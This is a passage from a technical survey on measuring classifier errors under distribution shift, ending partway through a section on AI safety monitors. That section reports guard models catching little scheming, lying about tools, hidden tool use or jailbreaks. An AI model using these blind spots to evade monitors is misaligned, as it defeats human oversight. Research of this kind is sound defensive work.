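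It confirmed nothing on samples from two public question-answering benchmarks. SliceLine, an older program that searches combinations of properties, had found a group in one of them with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, 20 of 34 properties showed a gap in error rate of at least 10 points in the first part of the data. Only one passed an ordinary significance test, with a p-value of 0.008. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, but the gap was 5 points in the second part of the data.

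The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, would have rejected that property without new data. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with q × r/L, where L is the number of properties tested and q is the tolerated share of false findings. With 34 properties and q at 10%, a lone finding needs a p-value below 0.003.

The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, followed by the same check on held-out cases, selected exactly the same properties as JANUS in all three main tests. It also produced fewer false reports when Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors of a benchmark with 41 properties, so that any pattern had to be false. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of these runs, and Benjamini–Hochberg did so in 1.4%. On this evidence, Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice.

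Neither check reliably finds moderate differences in small samples. In simulations with 110 to 160 labelled cases, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 points in less than 10% of runs, and reached 80% only when the gap was at least 36 points. An audit of that size that finds no subgroups is therefore weak evidence that none exist. By the usual formula, even an analyst who tests only one property needs about 385 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% error rate from a 40% one.

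### Changing one feature at a time

A confirmed subgroup shows only a correlation between a feature and the errors. If a filter misses many long requests, the cause could be their length or the topics people tend to write about at length. To find out which, one can change the suspected feature, keep the correct label the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers. They mainly test classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, so a classifier could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it appears. A language model suggests such patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. The researchers use statistical tests to discard patterns that aren't associated with a label,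 then check the classifier on cases where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A classifier that relies on the pattern will choose that label too often in these cases. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT, an older language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. One of the strongest associations in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, affected neither model. In film reviews, where words like "wonderful" are genuine evidence of a positive opinion, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Association with a label was therefore a poor predictor of whether a model had learned to use a pattern.

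One weakness of editing is that removing a word can also change a sentence's length or tone. When several patterns occurred together, the program removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. In a human check, 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label. The method also can't detect shortcuts that are hard to write as a simple rule, such as an author's style.

Correcting for a shortcut can reduce one type of error but increase another. On online comments that mention demographic groups, basing one training correction on the patterns from UNMASK instead of a plain list of suspicious words led to fewer false alarms on harmless comments but more missed toxic comments.

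### Probes that learned phrasing instead of harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to probes that use a language model's activations to detect harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. Their accuracy on other datasets ranged from 95% down to zero.

Each of those other datasets contains only one class, so the accuracies show which kind of error the probes made. On Dolly, a collection of harmless prompts, the probes were 79% to 95% accurate, so they wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, accuracy equals recall and never exceeded 44%. One probe flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. A possible explanation is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and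 the harmless ones mostly instructions, while the new harmful prompts are also worded as instructions.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Next, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of probes that were, this time, both trained and tested on AdvBench prompts.

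| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The prompts in the last two columns are harmless, so the Llama probe raised a false alarm on 79% of those that kept the suspicious phrasing, and on only 4% after rewording. Individual words also had an effect. The probes had false alarm rates of 40% to 80% on safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

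These results are strong evidence that phrasing influences the probes. But they come from harmless prompts, so a probe that labelled all reworded text harmless would score 100% in the last column. The complete test has a fourth condition, harmful requests in the new phrasing, which a probe that relies on phrasing should miss.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that good results on very different data can also hide a shortcut. They trained LLaMA-30B to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better. After training only on Python programming, the model was 84% accurate on questions about American history, which suggested that it had learned to judge instruction-following in general. But when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, models trained on ordinary instructions often chose the disobedient response.

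The judgements resembled those of a much simpler rule, which picks the response that a language model finds less surprising (the one with lower perplexity). Across all the shifts, the trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of examples, but with the correct answers on only 66%. In ordinary tests the less surprising response is often the right one, so accuracy stayed high. Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence that perplexity itself was the cue. If it were, models should have followed the rule most closely when it worked well on their training data, but the correlation was only 0.2. The models may have learned other features that are common in ordinary text.

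### Measuring whether two classifiers fail on the same cases

Wang and colleagues also found that simple classifiers based on word counts were nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, and took this as a sign that both relied on surface patterns. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, as we saw with the four classifiers that all scored 50%. Error consistency (κ), introduced at the start, tests the idea more directly.

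Suppose two classifiers are each 60% accurate, and they are right together or wrong together on 76% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would match on 52%. Then:

κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5

For two equally accurate classifiers, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that one copies the other's result on some cases and behaves independently on the rest. κ is the share of cases it would have to copy for the two to match as often as they do. Here, copying half the results and matching by chance on 52% of the other half gives 50% + 26% = 76%.

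κ is harder to interpret when the classifiers' accuracies differ. Classifiers that are 90% and 60% accurate can be both right or both wrong on at most 70% of cases, which limits κ to 0.29 even if the better one fails only where the other does. If one classifier makes no errors, κ is zero regardless of the other's errors. Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier would therefore work better on shifted data, where both make many errors, than on familiar data, where both are nearly perfect.

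κ also needs a large sample. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, which is roughly the difference that earlier work had reported between human–human and human–machine consistency. When they recalculated published comparisons with intervals, the general gap between people and machines survived, but many of the differences between individual vision models did not.

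With two classes, classifiers that are both wrong on a case must have given it the same label. With more classes they may not have, so Xu and colleagues use two further measures in their comparison of people with 31 image models:

- **Misclassification agreement** takes only the images that both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, corrected for chance.
- **Class-level error divergence** compares how each one's errors are distributed over the wrong labels, class by class. The two don't need to have seen the same images, so it can compare errors under different distortions. A higher value means less similar errors.

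The measures can disagree. In low-contrast photographs, people and models often failed on the same images but chose different wrong labels.

Earlier comparisons often averaged over all levels of a distortion. Xu and colleagues instead sorted the levels by how much they reduced human accuracy, and left out those at which people were guessing. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under heavy distortion the order reversed, and for blurred or noisy images the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision–language models were the most consistently similar to people, but no model matched people as well as people matched one another. So a classifier that makes human-like mistakes under moderate distortion may make different ones when the distortion gets worse.

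Other recent results show a gap of similar size. On the heavily distorted images of *LAION-C*, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about pictures, the best models had an error consistency of about 0.4 with the human consensus. A single participant's consistency with the other participants was 0.63 in the easiest viewing condition, but less than 0.4 when the pictures appeared only briefly.

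### Wrong answers that survive rewording

When labels are expensive, one option is to ask a language model the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested this on finance questions with known answers, mostly from professional exams. Despite the title, the models answered the questions themselves and did not judge other models' work. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each alteration. They then scored how consistently GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered.

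Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistent answers were still wrong less often (5.8%) than inconsistent ones (34%). Most errors were consistent because about 90% of all answers were consistent. Discarding the inconsistent answers would lower the error rate by only a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

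Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both got 282 wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 such items. Anyone who had two language models label a sample and accepted every label they agreed on would face the same problem. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because all the data come from 800 questions that each appear many times, so one mistake can be counted repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among consistent answers on a small sample with known labels before relying on consistency in a new field.

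## Estimating errors when the shifted data has no labels

Sometimes nobody can label even a small sample. A hospital may wait months to learn which patients had a disease, and a moderation team may have nobody who can read the language of the new messages. Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data, and some also estimate how many of its errors are misses. All assume something about the shift that can't be confirmed from the unlabelled data.

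### Why the same unlabelled data fit different errors

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can avoid such an assumption. Even if we knew everything about the old data, including the labels, and exactly how common each input is in the new data, the new labels could still be anything. To work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, we need an assumption about the shift that determines how often each new input is positive. Knowing this would also let us build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

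Suppose a filter had 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate on old data, half of which was positive. It now flags 26% of new cases, and at least three explanations fit that figure. In the table, misses and false alarms are shares of all cases.

| What changed | Base rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how common each label is | 20% | 90% | 10% | 2% | 8% | 90% |
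| Only how common each input is | 31% | 76% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| The base rate and both other rates | 50% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 1% | 74% |

The top row shows pure label shift. Positives make up 20% of the examples. The filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives, so it flags 18% + 8% = 26% of all examples.

The middle row shows the simplest form of covariate shift, where a filter flags every case with a certain yes/no feature. In the old data, 90% of cases with the feature were positive, as were 10% of those without it. If both percentages hold in the shifted data, 10% of the flagged cases are false alarms (2.6% of all cases) and 10% of the unflagged ones are misses (7.4% of all cases).

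Label shift and covariate shift give the same accuracy here, but most of the errors are false alarms under label shift and misses under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of explanations to show that any method that is right for one kind of shift will be wrong for the other. In the bottom row, accuracy is much lower and nearly all the errors are misses. Accuracy could even be 100%, if the classifier flagged exactly the positive cases, or zero, if it flagged exactly the negative ones.

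Theorists face the same limit when they try to guarantee a low error rate. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) starts from a standard upper bound on the error rate on shifted data. The bound is the sum of the error rate on the training data, a measure of how much the inputs have changed, and the "joint error", which is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier of a given type could achieve. In general, nobody can estimate the joint error without labels for the shifted data. Stavropoulos removes the need for the training error in the bound, but the joint error remains.

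Some algorithms in this field can reject the data instead of producing a classifier when the inputs look too different. But they must accept when the inputs have not changed, even in the textbook case where every "cat" label becomes "dog". Any classifier that is right about the old labels is then wrong about the new ones, so the joint error is 1 and the guarantee places no limit on the classifier's error on the new data.

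### Correcting for changed label frequencies

If only the label frequencies have changed, recall and the false alarm rate are the same as before. The predicted positive rate q then determines the base rate b:

q = b × recall + (1 − b) × false alarm rate

b = (q − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the filter, this gives (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, use the result to fill in the whole confusion matrix:

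misses = b × (1 − recall)

false alarms = q − b × recall

The correction therefore estimates the kinds of error as well as the accuracy. With more classes, each predicted label gives one equation. The label's share of the new predictions equals a sum over all true classes, where each term is the class's unknown share of the new data times the rate at which the classifier gave that label to members of the class in the old data. Solving these equations together amounts to inverting the old confusion matrix.

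The division magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new cases, the 26% has a margin of about 2.7 percentage points, and the resulting margin for the base rate is 3.4 points. If the recall were 55% and the false alarm rate 45%, the margin for the base rate would be about 31 points. If a classifier gives every case the same label, the two rates are equal and the formula divides by zero. The old rates are also estimates from a finite sample, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs confidence regions that allow for both sources of error.

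A wrong assumption distorts the estimates more than a small sample does. In the bottom row of the table, the correction would give a base rate of 20% and misses of 2%, when the true figures are 50% and 25%. More unlabelled data would reduce the random variation in these estimates but wouldn't correct them.

Two checks can partly test the label shift assumption. One is to look for an impossible result, such as the base rate of −6% that the formula would give if the filter flagged 5% of a large sample. The other, from *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), is to repeat the calculation with a different classifier, which should give the same base rate under pure label shift. Suppose a second filter had a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. At a base rate of 20%, it should flag 20% of the new cases. If it flags 35%, the formula gives a base rate of 40%, and the assumption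 is probably wrong. Agreement between the two filters is weaker evidence, because both may have started to miss the same cases.

*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that most reports on this correction come from controlled tests in which label shift was the only shift. The tests of LEAP have the same limitation. Volpi and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 100 cases, with randomly chosen class shares, from each of 29 two-class and 24 multi-class datasets. Their methods tended to predict accuracy better than earlier ones. The main tests scored only the estimated accuracy, so they provide less evidence about the separate estimates of misses and false alarms. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026), Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani added intervals to the estimates.

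Another way to estimate the new base rate is to use the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) recommend this in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* for cases such as flu, where the same symptoms are more likely to mean flu during flu season. The procedure, called expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess at the base rate, adjusts every case's probability to fit the guess, and uses the average adjusted probability as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. For example, if a patient had a 20% probability of flu when 10% of patients had it, the adjusted probability is 69% when 50% have it. As *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes, the procedure requires reasonably accurate initial probabilities.

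Error estimates made without labels can fall well short of the truth on real data. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied classifiers of retinal scans. Drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans, and the classifiers found only 14% of the drusen cases. Correcting the outputs with the true class shares raised this to 53%.

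The researchers also measured how far accuracy fell below a "consistency score", which is high when small changes to an image hardly affect the prediction. Using the true shares narrowed that gap from 0.264 to 0.162, but using shares estimated by expectation–maximisation narrowed it only to 0.224.

### Reweighting old cases to match new inputs

Under covariate shift, an analyst can reuse the old labelled cases by giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as importance weighting.

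Suppose a filter gets 5% of short messages and 30% of long ones wrong, and long messages have grown from 20% to 70% of the traffic. Each long message in the old data then gets a weight of 3.5, and each short one gets 0.375. The estimated error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%. Weighting the misses and false alarms separately gives the whole confusion matrix.

The method needs old cases that resemble every kind of new case. No weighting of daytime photographs can replace nighttime ones. The method also fails if messages of the same kind should now get different labels, or if the weights leave out a property that affects the errors. In the example, length would be the wrong property to weight by if the new long messages were also in a new language.

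*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPE, a related method for two-class classifiers of tabular data. PAPE can estimate any measure that depends on the confusion matrix. If the probabilities are calibrated, a flagged case with an 80% probability of being positive counts as 0.8 of a correct flag and 0.2 of a false alarm, and adding up such fractions gives an estimate of the matrix. Covariate shift usually spoils calibration, so PAPE first adapts the calibration to the shifted data, as explained in Kivimäki's slides for the work, *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025). This adaptation still depends on the relation between inputs and labels staying the same.

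### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to name the kind of shift, although its success still depends on the shift. They call it average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled familiar data that played no part in training. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
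3. Count the share of new cases with confidence above 0.7. If 65% of them exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The method can estimate accuracy correctly even if some answers above the threshold are wrong, as long as an equal number below it are right. These numbers are equal on familiar data, and the method assumes they are also equal on the new data. Average confidence, a simpler method that uses mean confidence as the accuracy estimate, relies on calibration instead. Neither condition guarantees the other. For example, if a classifier is calibrated on the new data and has 80% confidence in every case, average confidence correctly gives 80%, but a threshold of 0.7 gives 100%.

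Kalita and Singh compared thresholded confidence with average confidence in October 2026 on CIFAR-10 photographs that they had damaged in six ways at five strengths. They tested four image networks, each with a new final layer trained on undamaged photographs. The mean error of the accuracy estimates was 0.049 (4.9 percentage points) for thresholded confidence and 0.091 for average confidence. When they applied the threshold to their own consistency score instead of to confidence, the error was 0.124.

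Garg and colleagues had found larger advantages for thresholded confidence in some of their tests. On new versions of ImageNet, it was off by 0.8 points and average confidence by 6.0, both after temperature scaling. For this result, they measured confidence by the entropy of each prediction instead of its highest probability.

The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as dog breeds missing from training. On one dataset of living things, the estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points with familiar subgroups and 11.4 with new ones. On a dataset of objects, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points.

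*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that the method was also generally inaccurate for models with low accuracy on the shifted data, which is when an operator most needs a reliable estimate. The method's average error was about 12 points both on tissue images from a new hospital and on wildlife photographs from new cameras. Many wrong answers can remain above the threshold in cases like that of the toxicity classifier, which stayed confident while its accuracy fell to 52%.

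Thresholded confidence estimates only accuracy, and even a perfect estimate would not determine the kinds of error. If the filter that flags 26% of cases is known to be 74% accurate, its errors could be all false alarms (if there are no positives) or all misses (if 52% of cases are positive). With a base rate from another source, such as hospital records, the earlier formula for misses gives the split between the two. But an error of five percentage points in the estimated accuracy shifts the estimated misses by 2.5 points, which is half of all the positives if only 5% of cases are positive.

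### Estimating a confusion matrix from confidence

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended thresholded confidence to the whole confusion matrix. They set one confidence threshold for flagged cases and another for unflagged ones, so that on familiar data the share of cases above the threshold within each group matches the share classified correctly.

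Suppose a classifier flags 26% of new scans, and 80% of those exceed the threshold for flagged scans. Then an estimated 20.8% of all scans are correct flags and 5.2% are false alarms. If 95% of the unflagged scans exceed the threshold for unflagged scans, an estimated 3.7% of all scans are misses, and estimated recall is 20.8 / (20.8 + 3.7), or 85%.

The researchers tested this on chest X-rays from three collections. They trained separate classifiers on each collection for three conditions and applied each one to all three collections. Across all methods, estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 points on X-rays from the classifier's own collection and 5 points on those from the other two. The two-threshold method was the best overall when they also considered measures such as recall and precision. Averaging confidence within each group, which needs calibrated scores, gave poor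 estimates of recall and very poor estimates of precision.

The controlled tests were less encouraging. In one, the researchers added white bars to the X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. As they reduced that share in the test images, the classifier got worse. The estimates fell too, but not far enough, so they overstated its performance.

In the other test, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, starting from an original share of 38%. Every method performed poorly. True recall stayed constant, as it must under label shift, but the two-threshold method's estimates of recall changed with that share.

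The filter from the start of this section illustrates why. When half the cases were positive, 90% of its flags were correct. If the base rate falls to 10%, it flags 18% of cases, and only half of those flags are correct. Suppose its confidence is no higher for correct flags than for false alarms. Then 90% of flagged cases are still above the threshold, so the estimated share of correct flags stays at 90%. The estimate for unflagged cases doesn't change either.

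| Base rate falls from 50% to 10% | Misses | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold estimate | 8.2% | 1.8% | 66% |
| Truth | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The estimated accuracy of 90% is exactly right, but the estimated errors are mostly misses, while the real ones are mostly false alarms. Real classifiers are usually more confident when they are right, which would reduce the problem but may not remove it. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining such estimates with methods that detect and identify the shift.

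A different approach assumes that the class shares have stayed the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses optimal transport to measure how much the predictions would have to change to match the label mix of the training data. Most of its error estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to drift in the predicted labels.

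The simplest version uses only the label counts. For a filter that was trained on half-positive data and now flags 26% of cases, it gives an error rate of at least 24%. This is close to the true rate of 26% in the bottom row of the opening table, but under label shift the true rate is only 10%. Volpi and colleagues reject an earlier transport method for this use for the same reason. The radar method also estimates only the error rate, not the kinds of error.

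### Predicting accuracy from other models

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Anyone who knows the line can use a new model's accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on shifted data.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the pattern with two conditions that together guarantee an approximate line. The more accurate model of any pair must get right nearly everything the less accurate one does, and the shift must not change how often each combination of models succeeds by too much. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the weaker model was right where the stronger was wrong was below 9%.

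Neither condition is enough alone. In one of their constructed examples, three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data, and each model correctly classifies every input that the weaker ones do. After a large shift, their accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, so the middle model lies 20 points above the line through the other two.

Drawing the accuracy line takes labels from the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found a way around this by measuring agreement, the share of cases to which two models give the same label, which requires no true labels. For neural networks, whenever the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements between pairs of models, and the two lines nearly coincided. This is agreement-on-the-line. The algorithm has three steps:

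1. Compute each pair's agreement on familiar data and on shifted data.
2. Fit a line to these points after applying Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.
3. Put each model's familiar accuracy into the equation of that line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept

For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clear photographs should therefore get about 81% of the foggy ones right. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

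A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the shifted data, and needs at least three models. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight shifts where the lines fitted well. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run also worked, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests, so the analyst may not need to train many networks.

A poor fit to the agreement line is a sign that the method is unreliable. On the tissue images from the new hospital and the photos from the new wildlife cameras, the points were scattered and the average error rose to about 5 percentage points. That was still less than half the error of thresholded confidence on the same data. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines didn't match, even when each kind formed its own line.

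A good fit doesn't rule out every failure, because models can agree on wrong answers. If the "cat" and "dog" labels swapped meaning, the models would agree exactly as before, but their accuracy would collapse. Networks that all label noisy photographs "bottle" also agree completely. The analyst should remove collapsed models before fitting either line, because they can create a false link, as they did between California and Puerto Rico.

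Both lines predict accuracy only, not the kinds of error.

### Choosing a method for a known shift

The choice of estimation method depends on what people know about why the new data differs. For example, they may know that a disease has become more common or that a hospital has bought a new scanner.

| What is known about the shift | Suitable method | What it estimates | Reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
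| Only the class shares changed | Label-shift correction | Whole confusion matrix | Impossible shares, or different answers from two classifiers |
| The mix of inputs changed, but similar inputs keep the same labels | Importance weighting; PAPE for two-class tabular data | Whole confusion matrix | Few old cases resemble the new ones |
| Image quality changed, but classes and their shares did not | Thresholded confidence, with two thresholds for the kinds of error | Accuracy, or the whole confusion matrix | Low estimated accuracy, or new subgroups within a class |
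| As above, with several neural networks available | Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy only | Pairs of models scattered around the line |
| Labels changed meaning, or nobody knows what changed | None of these | Nothing reliable | |

When several kinds of shift may have occurred at once, running more than one method shows how much the estimate depends on the kind of shift assumed. If the estimates differ widely, labeling a few cases will be more informative than running another method. For the filter that flags 26% of cases, a random sample of 20 unflagged cases would contain an average of about 0.5 positives under label shift, but about seven if the base rate had risen to 50% and recall had fallen to 50%.

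## Judging the errors of safety monitors

The harm done by a classifier's errors depends on how serious each miss or false alarm is, as well as on how many of each there are. A false alarm from a safety monitor, which flags unsafe behaviour in AI systems, may take a reviewer a few minutes to check, while a miss may let an attacker get working instructions.

### What each error costs

Expected cost weighs misses and false alarms separately:

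expected cost = (cost per miss × misses) + (cost per false alarm × false alarms)

Suppose two monitors each screen a million requests. Monitor A misses 20 dangerous requests and raises 5,000 false alarms, while monitor B misses 60 and raises 1,000. B is more accurate (99.89% against 99.50%). If a false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $50, B's errors also cost less in total ($5,000 against $11,000). But if a miss costs $1,000, A's errors cost less ($30,000 against $62,000). A catches 40 more dangerous requests than B and raises 4,000 more false alarms, so A is better whenever a miss costs more than 100 false alarms do.

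A monitor's misses do more total harm than its false alarms when one miss is worse than all the false alarms raised per miss. Monitor A raises 250 false alarms for every miss and B raises about 17, so a miss must be more than 250 times as harmful as a false alarm for misses to do most of the harm in A, and more than about 17 times as harmful in B. When dangerous requests are rare, false alarms usually far outnumber misses, so they do most of the harm in something like a spam filter, but misses matter more when a single one could be catastrophic.

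The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If scores are calibrated, a request with score p has probability p of being dangerous, and flagging it is worthwhile when p × harm per miss exceeds (1 − p) × harm per false alarm. If a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. This calculation is unreliable if a shift in the data makes the scores miscalibrated.

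Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the cybersecurity classifiers guarding its models to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. It went further in biology, launching the model with almost all queries in that field blocked because misuse could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Flagged requests go to a less capable model, so a user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none.

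That loss can still be large. According to the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Without one, we can't tell from the 85% figure whether the expected loss fell.

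### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

It is hard to test how a monitor handles a new kind of failure, because developers train guard models on large collections of unsafe conversations that may already include it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set of data in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), leaves seven known types of failure out of the training data and uses them as tests.

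The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To build it, the researchers took prompts from an existing dataset, had one language model write replies with different levels of harmful intent, and had another score the harm. In four of the seven test sets, the prompts are unlike those in training. In the other three (scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies), only the assistant's replies are unlike those in training.

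For each monitor, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. They measured the share of each unsafe set that scored above that threshold. The table gives the results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The last column adds a detector of unfamiliar input, explained below.

| Test set | Flagged by guard model | Flagged by guard model and detector |
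|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming (reasoning that contains a hidden harmful plan) | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling replies that push users towards harm | 82.7% | 87.8% |
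| **Average of the eight unsafe sets** | **38.8%** | **44.8%** |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The guard model's recall drops from 90.8% on familiar failures to an average of 31.3% on the seven unfamiliar types. The published average of 38.8% is higher because it includes the familiar set. The 31.3% average describes none of the seven types well, because the guard model catches most controlling replies and almost no tool deception or insecure code.

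The controlling replies may also be more familiar than the other types. Feng and colleagues had a language model check a sample of the training data for the failures they meant to exclude. It flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of conversations and each of the other types in less than 3%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some were real, they would help explain the high recall.

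The Swahili conversations are harmless examples that the researchers translated by machine to measure false alarms on unfamiliar data. The guard model flagged none of the 500, so it made no false alarms. But if its scores for Swahili had the same distribution as its scores for familiar safe conversations, it would have flagged about 1%, or five, and the chance of flagging none would be only 0.7%. It also flagged none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code, where a 1% rate would give about 20. On both sets, it defaults to "safe" whether or not the conversation is harmful.

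Loosening the threshold can change a fallback label, but it helped only a little here. Raising the allowed false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations from 1% to 2% increased average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%.

A larger model didn't solve the problem either. A guard model with 27 billion parameters had an average recall of 40.4%. The researchers also trained six guard models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all six flagged 0.0% of the insecure code.

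Training on more varied data had mixed effects. For each failure type, the researchers trained a new guard model on the original data plus the other six types. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, but only to 1.9% on insecure code. To check whether variety itself helped, they also trained guard models that each had one extra type. For jailbreaks, at least one of these models flagged 68.6% of conversations, compared with 61.2% for the single model trained on all six other types. The comparison favours the group, though, because several monitors that each have a 1% false alarm rate can have a combined rate above 1%.

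MOOD's guard models were trained on much less safety data than commercial ones, which should do better on many of these failures but still have gaps. In *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers, the best ready-made guard model flagged 27% of the complete task descriptions. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17% despite differing greatly in size, which the paper takes as a sign that training data limits recall.

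### Adding a detector of unfamiliar input

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. A detector of unfamiliar input estimates how much it differs from the training data, and an operator can flag conversations that score high on either. The detector in the table uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape:

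distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

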